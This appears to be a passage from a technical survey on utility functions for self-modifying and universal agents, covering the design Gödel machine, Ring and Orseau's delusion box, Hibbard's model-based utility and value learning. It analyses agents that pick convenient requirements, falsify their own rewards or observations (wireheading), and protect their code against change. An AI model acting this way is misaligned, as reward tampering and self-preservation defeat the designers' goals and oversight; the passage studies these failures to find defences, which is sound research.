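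Hein and Condat also let u_meta contain other criteria for a good design sequence, such as the originality of its designs, if the machine can expect originality to raise u. Such a criterion might be much easier to evaluate than lifetime reward, but using it would forfeit the guarantee of Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem unless the machine had also proved that more originality means more reward. For example, buyers might pay extra for the first few unusual cars and then lose interest. A machine that kept rewriting itself for originality would then make itself worse as measured by u.

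### Where the requirements are

To score a car, the machine has to check it against requirements. Hein and Condat interpret this check in two ways, depending on where the requirements are.

On the first interpretation, the requirements belong to the environment. A customer has a specification, the machine submits a concept, and the environment returns a reward. The utility function then has the form

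ũ: C × Φ → ℝ

which means that it takes a concept from the set C and a requirement from the set Φ and returns a real number. Hein and Condat treat concepts as part of the machine's state and requirements as part of the environment's state. So ũ depends on the same two things as Schmidhuber's utility function, but only on the parts that matter for design.

On the second interpretation, the requirements are inside the machine, as its own expectations of what the environment will reward. The utility function becomes

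u(c, φ, e) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | c, φ, e ]

This is Schmidhuber's formula, except that after the bar the concept c and the requirement φ replace the full state of the machine.

Hein and Condat prefer the second interpretation as an account of engineering because it captures the distinction between verification and validation. The machine can check a car against φ, and it can also modify φ if cars that satisfy it don't earn the expected reward. On the first interpretation, the machine has no requirement of its own to correct, so if a customer's specification leaves out something the customer needs, the customer has to discover the omission.

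### An example with two cars

Hein and Condat don't work through a numerical example or mention the difficulties below. A small invented example shows most of them.

Suppose the machine can design a frugal car, c₁, or a fast car, c₂. Requirement φ₁ is the expectation that buyers reward frugality, and φ₂ is the expectation that they reward speed. A car earns a reward of either 10 or 0. The probability of earning 10 is 0.8 if the car matches what buyers want and 0.2 if it doesn't.

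| | φ₁: buyers reward frugality | φ₂: buyers reward speed |
|---|---|---|
| c₁, the frugal car | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| c₂, the fast car | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

With φ₁ fixed, the machine should design the frugal car, which scores 8 rather than 2. With φ₂ fixed, it should design the fast car. If φ₁ is fixed but buyers want speed, the frugal car scores 8 but its average reward is only 2. This is an ordinary mistake that will eventually show up in the rewards.

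If the machine may choose φ together with c, its score no longer depends on what buyers want. It can choose the frugal car with φ₁ or the fast car with φ₂, and it scores 8 either way. If buyers want speed, the frugal car will earn 2 and the fast car will earn 8, but the utility function rates the two choices equally. Any small advantage for the frugal car, such as taking slightly less time to design, would make the machine choose the wrong car.

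The formal fault is using a conditional expectation when the machine controls the condition. If the machine reads φ₁ in a reliable survey of buyers, it has evidence that buyers want frugal cars, and 8 is the right expectation for c₁. If it writes φ₁ into its own memory because φ₁ goes well with c₁, it has learned nothing about buyers. E[reward | c₁, φ₁] is written the same way in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the machine discovered the requirement or picked it.

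The third condition, e, doesn't remove the problem. If e includes what buyers want, φ has no effect on the expectation, since buyers don't react to a line in the machine's memory. With buyers who want speed, u(c₁, φ₁, e) and u(c₁, φ₂, e) would both be 2. The machine would gain nothing by choosing φ, but requirements would also serve no purpose in the formula. If e doesn't include what buyers want, φ has to supply that information, and the machine can choose whichever φ gives the highest score.

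Hein and Condat probably don't intend the machine to choose φ in this way, because they describe requirements as changing in response to reward, but nothing in the formula prevents it. One fix is to let the machine maximise over c alone, while a separate procedure sets φ using only evidence. Another is to treat φ as an uncertain fact and average over it, so that the machine doesn't choose it. If the probability that buyers want frugality is 0.3, the frugal car scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 and the fast car scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2, so the machine designs the fast car.

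On the first interpretation of verification, the machine can't choose φ in this way as long as it really can't influence the requirements, because the environment determines the column of the table and the machine chooses only the row. Hein and Condat's preferred interpretation lets the machine correct a bad requirement, but it also lets the machine adopt a convenient one.

### Revising a requirement after a disappointing reward

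Hein and Condat give no rule for modifying a requirement in response to reward, and the example shows why the machine needs one. Suppose the machine holds φ₁ and sells a frugal car that earns nothing. This happens with probability 0.2 even if φ₁ is right, so a machine that dropped φ₁ at once would often drop a correct requirement. Three failures in a row are much stronger evidence against φ₁, since their probability is 0.2³ = 0.008 if buyers want frugality and 0.8³ = 0.512 if they want speed. The machine could use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of φ₁ and φ₂, but it would also need starting probabilities and a policy for acting on the results.

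The rule would also have to produce the replacement requirement. With only two requirements on the list, giving up one means adopting the other, but a real design program that learns its 3-litre limit was wrong could lower the limit, raise it, add a requirement for luggage space, or conclude that buyers don't care about fuel. Each change might fit the same disappointing sales. A rule that rewarded the machine for satisfying its requirements would push it toward ones that are easy to meet, such as a limit of 50 litres per 100 kilometres, which would let almost any car pass verification.

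### Which utility function judges the rewrite

Hein and Condat write that the transformational system can modify R, π_env and u. However, their equation for changing the problem solver covers R and π_env and assumes that u stays the same, while their equation for self-modification covers the other parts of the machine but not u. The paper therefore doesn't specify how a change to u should work.

The default u_meta depends on the target theorem, which compares two utilities. If both come from the present u, the machine follows Schmidhuber's rule and changes its goal only when u rates the change as an improvement. If both come from the new function, the machine might replace u with a function that gives a million to any program with the new code and nothing to any other, and the theorem would hold trivially. If each side uses its own function, the new one could be u multiplied by 100. It would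 rank cars the same way as u in every situation, but a car that scored 8 would now score 800, and the machine would count the change as a huge improvement.

It is also unclear whether the machine should judge rewrites by u(c, φ, e) at all. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof searcher but leaves the current car and fuel limit untouched. Then c, φ and e don't change, so neither does u(c, φ, e). The target theorem would amount to 8 > 8, which is false, so the machine would reject the kind of rewrite that Schmidhuber considered easy to justify. To distinguish the two programs, it needs the full state s, because only s includes the program.

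Hein and Condat write the target theorem with the full state and don't explain how the formula with c and φ fits into it. The most charitable reading is that the machine compares designs with u(c, φ, e) and programs with Schmidhuber's original u(s, Env). This would also limit the harm from choosing φ. A rewrite that installed a convenient requirement would raise the machine's score for its designs but not the expected reward of the whole machine, so the original function would give no reason to accept it. On this reading, however, expected reward is still the utility function that governs self-modification, and concepts and requirements only organise the search for designs.

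### The description and the car

Hein and Condat describe verification as essentially proving that a system and its components satisfy their requirements. The proof concerns c, a description inside the machine, while buyers respond to the physical car. If the description leaves out the drag from a roof rack, the machine can validly prove that the car uses 2.8 litres per 100 kilometres, and the real car may still use 3.3. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't reveal the error, because every step follows from the description.

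*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which Hein co-wrote, separates the two more clearly by borrowing notation from John von Neumann's theory of machines that build machines. A designing machine produces instructions, and a constructor uses them to build an object. Utility over concepts scores the instructions, but reward normally depends on the object, so construction errors can make the reward differ from the utility.

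Hein and Condat allow for testing prototypes, which narrows this gap. They also allow the environment to be a simulation, which introduces another gap, between how a car performs in the simulation and how it performs in reality. A machine that searches very widely for high-scoring designs is likely to find some that score well because of the simulation's errors.

### Turning a requirement into a number

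The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the example were made up. A working machine would need a way to derive such numbers from facts like "this car uses 3.1 litres". Engineers have developed several ways to do this for self-adaptive systems, which are software systems that reconfigure themselves while running to keep meeting their requirements.

The usual approach gives partial credit. *Providentia* (Bowers, Fredericks and colleagues, 2019) attaches a utility function with values from 0 to 1 to each requirement in a goal model, a diagram that breaks a system's broad goals into specific ones. One of its systems copies data to distant servers. Ideally, none of these servers should be passive, meaning able to receive messages but not send them. The utility of this requirement is 1 if no server is passive, 0 if at least 20% are, and falls linearly in between, so 10% gives 0.5. A fuel limit could work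 the same way. If 3 litres or less scored 1 and 10 litres or more scored 0, a car that used 6.5 litres would score 0.5, and one that used 3.1 litres would score almost 0.99. A yes-or-no limit of 3 litres would treat the last car as no better than one that used 10.

*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) presents a language for specifying requirements under uncertainty. The language is based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Automatic Derivation of Utility Functions for Monitoring Software Requirements* (Ramirez and Cheng, 2011) presents a way to derive the functions automatically, instead of having engineers write them by hand as in Bowers and colleagues' system.

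Broad goals such as low power consumption are harder to score directly, so Bowers and colleagues score them as weighted sums of specific requirements. Their program searches for good weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates sets of weights and keeps those that give the highest overall satisfaction in a simulation with random faults. Some requirements are absolute, and violating any of them makes the total score 0.

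This search partly resembles a machine that chooses φ along with c. The weights define what it means to satisfy the broad goal, and the program selects them partly because they make satisfaction high. A score can therefore rise because the system runs better or because weight has shifted to requirements it was already meeting. In Bowers and colleagues' example of minimising power, the largest weight, 0.374, went to measuring the workload accurately, which is an odd measure of power use. But in their earlier experiments on the data-copying system, the optimised weights also led to significantly fewer violations of specific requirements. This is better evidence of a real improvement, because the number of violations doesn't depend on the weights.

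Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, object to most scores of this kind. They argue that a satisfaction degree of 0.7 for the goal of fast ambulance response corresponds to nothing measurable, so nobody can check the estimate even after the system is running. They prefer quantities with a physical meaning, such as the probability that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of the first call. In their example, the target is 95% and the present value is 80%.

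Letier and van Lamsweerde point out that a measurable quantity can still be the wrong one to use. They mention average response time as an alternative measure for the ambulance service. Suppose one service reaches nine patients in 5 minutes each and a tenth in 55 minutes, while another reaches all ten in 12 minutes each. The first has the better average, 10 minutes against 12, but only the second reaches every patient within 14 minutes.

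Hein and Condat's formula answers the objection about meaning, since its value is an expected reward, which the machine can compare with the reward it receives. But satisfying φ affects that value only through μ, the probabilities of the environment's responses, so the designers or the machine would still have to work out how much more buyers will pay for a car that uses 3.1 litres than for one that uses 6.5.

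### An agent that adapts when its requirements change

Years before the design Gödel machine, a program at Georgia Tech adapted itself to new requirements without using proofs. *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution* (Murdock, 2000) describes this program, REM (Reflective Evolutionary Mind), which runs agents that come with a model of themselves. The model lists the agent's tasks, the methods it uses for each task, and the knowledge those methods need. When a user gives an agent a task it wasn't built for, REM uses the model to work out which parts to change.

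In the main experiment, the agent was a program that planned how to take devices apart, and the new task was to assemble a roof from boards and screws. The user also told REM that assembly is the inverse of disassembly. REM then proposed changes throughout the agent, replacing unscrewing with screwing and reversing the order of steps, so that "unscrew, then remove" became "place, then screw".

Some of the proposals conflicted. One inverted each action as the agent added it to a plan, and another inverted each action as the agent carried it out. Together, the inversions would cancel out and the agent would go back to taking things apart. Murdock considered having REM deduce which combinations were consistent, but this would have required proving theorems about many complex statements, which is often intractable. Instead, REM left the choice open and ran the modified agent, using Q-learning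 to find a combination that produced an assembled roof.

Murdock compared REM with Graphplan, a general-purpose planner, and with Q-learning alone on assembling roofs of up to seven boards. In one design, each new board blocked access to the screws beneath it, so only one order of assembly would work. As the number of boards grew, the time Graphplan and Q-learning took rose by several orders of magnitude, while REM's stayed nearly constant. In an easier design without the blocking, Graphplan was faster than REM. Murdock acknowledges that the comparison put Q-learning at a disadvantage, because each method solved each problem only once and Q-learning could not benefit from experience.

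REM's success is evidence that an agent can redesign itself for a new requirement by combining a self-model with trial and error, at least in a small simulated world. It provides little evidence about how an agent could discover the right requirement, because the user stated the new task in a form that REM could check.

The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) suggests using language models to change requirements while a system runs, which it describes as still a significant challenge. Several models could take different roles and refine the requirements through discussion, using current information about the running system and feedback from users. This could supply the revisions that Hein and Condat leave unspecified. Users' comments would also carry more information than a single reward, since a buyer can explain that the car has no room for luggage. A Gödel machine would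 still have to prove that acting on the discussion was worthwhile.

### Limits and later use

Hein and Condat did not build their machine. They acknowledge this as an important limitation and leave a demonstration to future work. They also accept that the machine is subject to the limits on provability that apply to any Gödel machine. They cite Laurent Orseau, who studies self-modifying agents and expects Gödel machines to need an extremely large amount of computation for reasonably complex practical problems.

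Other limits come from the subject of design. The machine can work only on things it can describe in a formal language. Formal engineering languages can describe complex systems, but they can't generate designs without further mechanisms and a store of knowledge. Hein and Condat think a practical version would need a more extensive formal framework for systems engineering than any that existed in 2018. For example, the framework would need rules for what happens when physical components, not just software, are joined.

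*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* proposes using the design Gödel machine on a probe to another star, too far from Earth to wait for instructions. The probe would survey the available resources, take a requirement such as an airtight volume, generate designs such as an aluminium hull, and check them by simulation or testing. It might build small prototypes first to save material. The proposal is a sketch and adds no procedure for revising requirements.

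The same paper argues that a probe based on a Gödel machine would do at least as well, in every environment and for every goal, as a simpler probe with a fixed set of actions, because it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the result will be better. This claim is too strong, because the proofs would start from axioms about a star system that nobody has visited, and searching for them would take computing time that the simpler probe could use to explore. The paper also raises the open question of how to ensure that a probe able to modify its own utility function would not take harmful actions.

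## Utility computed from the agent's learned model of the world

Schmidhuber's machine and the design Gödel machine both add up rewards they receive as inputs. A car-designing program that gained control of its own inputs could give itself the highest possible reward without designing a car. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that gives an agent this control a "delusion box". Hibbard responded with a different kind of utility function. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then scores the state of the world according to that model instead of scoring its sensor readings.

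### Four agents and a delusion box

In Ring and Orseau's set-up, every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. The box runs a small program on the observation, and the agent writes that program as part of each action. At first the program leaves observations as they are. Ring and Orseau ask which agents would change the program once they had explored enough to be fairly sure that the box existed.

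Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan like AIXI, with unlimited computation, but have different utility functions:

- The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once only, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of this.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
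- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to get observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least p. Not using it gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, where the second term assumes the agent would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 2/3 when r̄ is 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ is 0.9. Exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1, so the agent will eventually use the box unless r̄ is already 1.

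The goal-seeking agent uses the box sooner. If the box can show the goal after one step and actually reaching the goal takes five, using the box is worth p/2 and reaching the goal is worth at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/16. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to output something monotonous, which it can then predict perfectly.

Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use the box. The box's output comes from a program the agent wrote, so unlike output from the real environment, it can't help the agent tell one environment containing a box from another. They argue this for a version of the agent that knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all of these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

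The reward-seeking agent needs the box only to falsify its reward, so it can still see everything else, whereas the other two agents that use the box overwrite their view of the world. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent still has its code to protect. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

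Requiring an agent to prove that a change to itself is useful does not help. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent the use of the delusion box, and its utility function u counts reward gained by tampering like any other reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the box, but a car program with that utility function would have no reason to prefer a good car to an informative failure.

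### Infer a model, then score it

Hibbard took the solution in *Model-based Utility Functions* from introspection. Hibbard's dogs were out of sight and the kitchen was quiet, so Hibbard believed they were resting there and judged them reasonably happy. This judgment came from a mental model of the dogs, not from seeing them. Watching a film on television changes what people see without changing what they believe about their dogs.

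The agent's first step is to find the program q that best explains its history h, which includes its own actions as well as its observations. It picks the q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit therefore halves the program's score.

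Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin produces them with probability 0.125, so if the coin's program is two bits shorter, the agent prefers the coin. After 30 observations, 24 of them ones, the first program gives the data about 320 times the probability that the coin does, so the agent prefers it even though it is longer.

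The second step is to average utility over the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent can't observe. The function u_q assigns each z a utility, and the sum weights each utility by the probability of that z given what the agent has done and seen.

Suppose the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he isn't. The agent hasn't seen him for a week, and its model gives a probability of 0.9 that he is healthy. Its utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the agent tapes a photograph of a healthy John Smith over its camera, the taping is part of its history, so an accurate model attributes the healthy face to the photograph, and the utility stays at 0.9. An agent that scored the camera image would get 1. For this reason, Hibbard insists that the utility function depend on actions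 as well as observations.

Choosing a single model ignores the probability that another is correct. If one program has a probability of 0.51 and its only rival 0.49, the formula scores the world as if the first were certainly true, and one more observation could reverse their ranking and change the utility abruptly. Also, no known algorithm finds the best program, so a real agent would have to limit its search to short programs or use an approximate learning method.

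### Matching "John Smith" to something in the model

The designers have to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. In Hibbard's approach, they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and a procedure that searches the model for the corresponding structure. The specification can contain almost anything that would help the search, such as a person's name, address, physical description, pictures and recordings.

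Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designers know about the environment. For a game like chess, they know the environment completely and can program the model and the utility function together. The physical world is too complex for that, but they know that it contains people, businesses and pollutants, and they can describe these. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a model-based utility function at all. Hibbard doubts that any other kind of utility function would do better in this case. A reward signal works only if the environment reliably rewards what the agent should be doing, and in that case the designers already know a great deal about the environment.

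The search can fail because nothing in the model fits the specification or because several things fit equally well. The agent then either fails or keeps exploring in the hope of learning a model that contains a match. If the search does find a match, that match may no longer hold after the model changes.

The agent needs a different utility function until it has a model to search, so Hibbard gives it a training function that rewards learning. It switches to the model-based function once its predictions are good enough. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) suggests that the training function could be that of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. In a changing world, the agent might alternate between the training and model-based functions.

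Hibbard assumes that a matching procedure exists but doesn't supply one. This is a large gap because the models engineers now build are hard to search. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such models often work in a latent space, predicting compressed lists of numbers instead of images or sensor readings. Training determines what each number stands for, and none is labeled "John Smith". The survey also cautions that a world model is not a complete ontology of reality, so the model may not represent John Smith's health at all.

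Millidge (2023), in *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, argues that people can't in practice write down the utility functions they want for complex environments, so any agent they build will have to use one trained on examples of states paired with utilities. This training could also do the matching, since the examples would show which states count as "healthy". Like any learned function, though, the utility function may give wrong answers for states unlike its examples.

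### Two worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard tests the idea on two tiny simulated worlds. One contains a hidden switch, which the environment sets at random every four steps and leaves unchanged in between. At each step the agent guesses the switch's next position, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The agent sees the switch through a single observation, and it has a delusion box that lets it override that observation with any value.

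The agent can discover that the observation and the switch are different. If it overrides the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something must have stored that value in the meantime, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the switch. The specification "the environment variable that is observed" matches this variable.

An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three of every four steps and must guess on the fourth. Its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the override on loses track of the switch and is right half the time, so its average utility is 0.5. The model-based agent can work this out from its model, so it doesn't leave the override on. An agent that scored its guesses against the observation would leave it on, because it could then make every observation match its guess.

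| What the agent scores its guess against | Average utility if it watches | Average utility if it leaves the override on |
|---|---|---|
| The switch, according to its model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |

The agent in this example might still use the box occasionally. If it looks at the switch just after each random setting, it knows the switch's position for the next three steps, so it would neither lose nor gain anything by overriding its observations during those steps.

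Hibbard's other world has three hidden variables that normally run through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and has to match the third, which always equals the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier. An agent that keeps watching is therefore always right. (Hibbard's book puts its accuracy at 0.99, apparently by mistake.) If the agent leaves the box on, disruptions accumulate unseen until it is right only half the time. Using the box for even one step lowers its chance of being right on the next step from 1 to 0.99, and Hibbard proves that the agent won't use it.

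### When looking is worthwhile

Hibbard explains both results by saying that the agent must sharpen its probabilities for the hidden states to maximise utility, and must keep observing to do so. This is true of guessing games, where the agent's utility depends on how much it knows, but not in general, as John Smith's case shows.

Suppose the agent can watch John Smith but can't affect his health. Its utility is 1 if he is well and 0 if he is ill, and he is well with probability 0.9, so its expected utility without looking is 0.9. Looking would make the agent more certain of his health but wouldn't raise its expected utility, because it would find him well nine times out of ten and ill once in ten, which also averages 0.9.

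Now suppose the agent has a medicine that cures the illness but makes a healthy person ill. Without looking, its best choice is to withhold the medicine, which gives a utility of 0.9. If it looks first, it can give the medicine only when John Smith needs it, which raises its utility to 1. Looking adds 0.1 because the agent can act on what it sees.

The agent avoids the box for two reasons. First, an accurate model takes the box into account, so falsified observations don't raise the agent's expected utility in any version of the example. Second, the agent benefits from keeping its view clear, but only if the box would hide information it could use.

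Hibbard concedes that this second reason disappears in a deterministic world, since an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random. That is only a partial answer, because even in a random world the agent has no reason to look if it can't use the information, as in the version without medicine. An indifferent agent might turn its camera off just to save power.

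### Utility over observations and utility over world states

Replacing reward with another utility function is not enough to make an agent care about the world. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI to an agent trying to raise some bars on a screen without connecting them to anything outside, and proposes a utility function over the whole history instead. But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has no reward signal and still uses the delusion box, because its goal refers only to observations. More generally, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) states that an agent that can optimise only its input can't value parts of the world it doesn't observe, and would tamper with that input if it could.

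Current theory still includes goals about observations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes two ways to represent an agent's goals. One is a utility function over trajectories, or courses of events. The other is a target distribution g over observations, which is equivalent to giving each observation x a utility of log g(x). If g assigns a probability of 0.9 to seeing a healthy John Smith and 0.1 to seeing an ill one, these observations have utilities of about −0.1 and −2.3. The taped photograph would give the agent the higher utility at every step.

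Mathematically, though, the two kinds of utility are less distinct than they sound. Hibbard's agent infers its model from its history, so its utility is ultimately a function of actions and observations too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a function of the history can achieve. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. Its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

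If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that takes the whole history as input and gives reward only for following that policy. On this grid, it would give reward if the agent took one step up and one step to the right, then stopped. An agent with this reward function gains nothing from fake diamonds. But designers who could write such a function would already know what the agent should do, and could program it to do that. A model is useful because it summarises a long history in terms closer to what the designers care about, such as where the diamonds are, though it contains no information that the history lacks.

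In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that an agent like AIXI has an optimal policy if its utility function over histories is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, the agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, with no discount for delay. It always does better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

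Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to score a history when a model stops making predictions partway through, as some of the programs that AIXI considers do. The usual interpretation is that the agent has died, but they propose that the agent doesn't know what comes next and should assume the worst.

Whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their environments, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end means death, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because this environment has no smaller reward. Their formula then gives the risky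 policy a value of 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

These results greatly widen the range of goals that the theory of universal agents covers, but they don't determine which utility function designers should write. A continuous function can still give its highest value to a history full of flattering observations.

### An agent that scores its own model

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid the box. Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea, which they call belief-based rewards, and come closer to a general result. They represent the agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects and check whether any path leads from its actions, through some kind of tampering, to higher reward.

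The agent might tamper with its own model. An agent that expects to plan with a different model later may have a reason to preserve its present one, because a reward function written for the old model could assign the wrong rewards when applied to the new one. The agent has no reason to influence its later model if it plans as if it will always use its present one. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

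For agents of the second kind, Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the delusion-box problem, but only if the reward function can tell from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to earn reward by coming to hold those beliefs. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. A model that the agent trains to predict its observations doesn't need to represent a disease that will never show up in them, even if the designers care about that disease.

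Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agrees that the method needs an accurate model but argues that any agent with a bad model will have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while drying their hair. Hibbard underestimates the danger, because an agent that searches for highly rated plans is likely to find ones that its model overrates, just as a design program can find designs that score well only because of errors in its simulation.

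*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes this worry precise by calling a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The main theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and agents that can vary the probabilities of their actions continuously. In this setting, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or scores them all the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help. The theorem shows that misranked pairs exist, but it doesn't show that an agent will choose the worse policy from one of them, and many of the misrankings may be tiny.

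The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before large misrankings become possible. Let δ be the model's greatest error in predicting the next state, measured as the most probability it puts in the wrong place. Let ε be the tolerance, so that a misranking counts only if the model and reality each prefer their favourite by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such misranking can occur if the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

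H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps. These figures are optimistic for Hibbard's agent, because the theorem assumes that the model and reality have the same states and that the agent knows the correct reward for each. An agent that had matched "John Smith" to the wrong man could misrank its plans badly even with a perfect model.

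## An unknown goal, with reward as evidence about it

Hibbard's designers have to specify what they want before the agent has learned its world model. In another approach, the agent has a fixed goal but starts out unsure what it is, and treats rewards and other observations as evidence about it. On this view, a car-designing program that gives up a fuel limit after poor sales has learned more about its goal, which stays the same.

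### Dewey's formula

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) × [ Σ P(U | h′) × U(h′) ]

Here h is the history so far, and the first sum covers every complete history h′ that might follow. The second sum covers the candidate utility functions U. Each U gives h′ a score, which the agent weights by the probability that U is the right one, given everything in h′. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that these are the probabilities the agent would assign if h′ came about, rather than its present ones.

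This detail can determine whether the agent is willing to learn. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to bake the cake or cause the deaths, depending on the answer. If it scores these outcomes with its present probabilities, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so it doesn't ask. If it scores them with the probabilities it would have after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

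The designers have to supply the candidate goals, their starting probabilities, and the rule P(U | h′) that links evidence to goals. The agent can't learn this rule from experience, because it needs the rule to learn anything about its goal. Suppose a car program's rule was based on the assumption that customers pay most for what they like least. The program would draw the wrong conclusion from every sale, and more sales would not correct the error.

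### Revising a requirement with Bayes' rule

The two-car example for the design Gödel machine fits this approach if each requirement stands for a candidate utility function. As before, buyers reward frugality under φ₁ and speed under φ₂. A car that matches what they want earns 10 with probability 0.8, and one that doesn't earns 10 with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the car earns 0.

Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.7 for φ₁. Averaged over the two requirements, the frugal car is then worth 6.2 and the fast car 3.8, so the program builds the frugal car. If that car earns nothing, Bayes' rule gives φ₁ a new probability of

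(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38 ≈ 0.37

and the program switches to the fast car.

| | Before the sale | If the frugal car earns 0 | If the frugal car earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of φ₁ | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Value of the frugal car | 6.2 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| Value of the fast car | 3.8 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

This supplies the revision rule that Hein and Condat do not specify, and it keeps the program from choosing whichever requirement is convenient. The program also benefits from learning. Before the first sale, the expected value of its second car is 6.8 if it will take the result into account and 6.2 if it won't.

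However, the rule can only move probability between requirements on the list. Suppose buyers want luggage space, and neither car ever sells. A failed frugal car lowers the probability of φ₁ from 0.70 to 0.37, and a failed fast car raises it back to 0.70, so the program would alternate between the two cars forever. Adding a third hypothesis, that buyers want neither car, would let the program detect the problem but not work out what to build instead. Each pair of failures would quadruple the odds of that hypothesis relative to the other two.

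Treating reward as evidence also lets the program discount a misleading reward. The post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* suggests that people learn about their own values this way. Its narrator enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and then feels disgust on hearing that they are ant larvae. The narrator first counts the disgust against the dish, but partly reverses that judgment because people's automatic aversion to eating insects would produce the disgust whatever the narrator's values were. A car program could reason similarly about a month when a bank strike stopped all car sales. A reward of 0 would then be equally likely under both requirements, so the probability of φ₁ would stay at 0.7.

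The same calculation applies to rewards the program fakes. If it gives itself a reward of 10, that reward is certain under both requirements, so the program should learn nothing from it. But this works only if the linking rule classifies the reward as fake.

### Value reinforcement learning

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) look for a way to protect the agent's learning without listing every kind of fake reward. They use "wireheading" to mean an agent tampering with its own reward signal, as with the delusion box.

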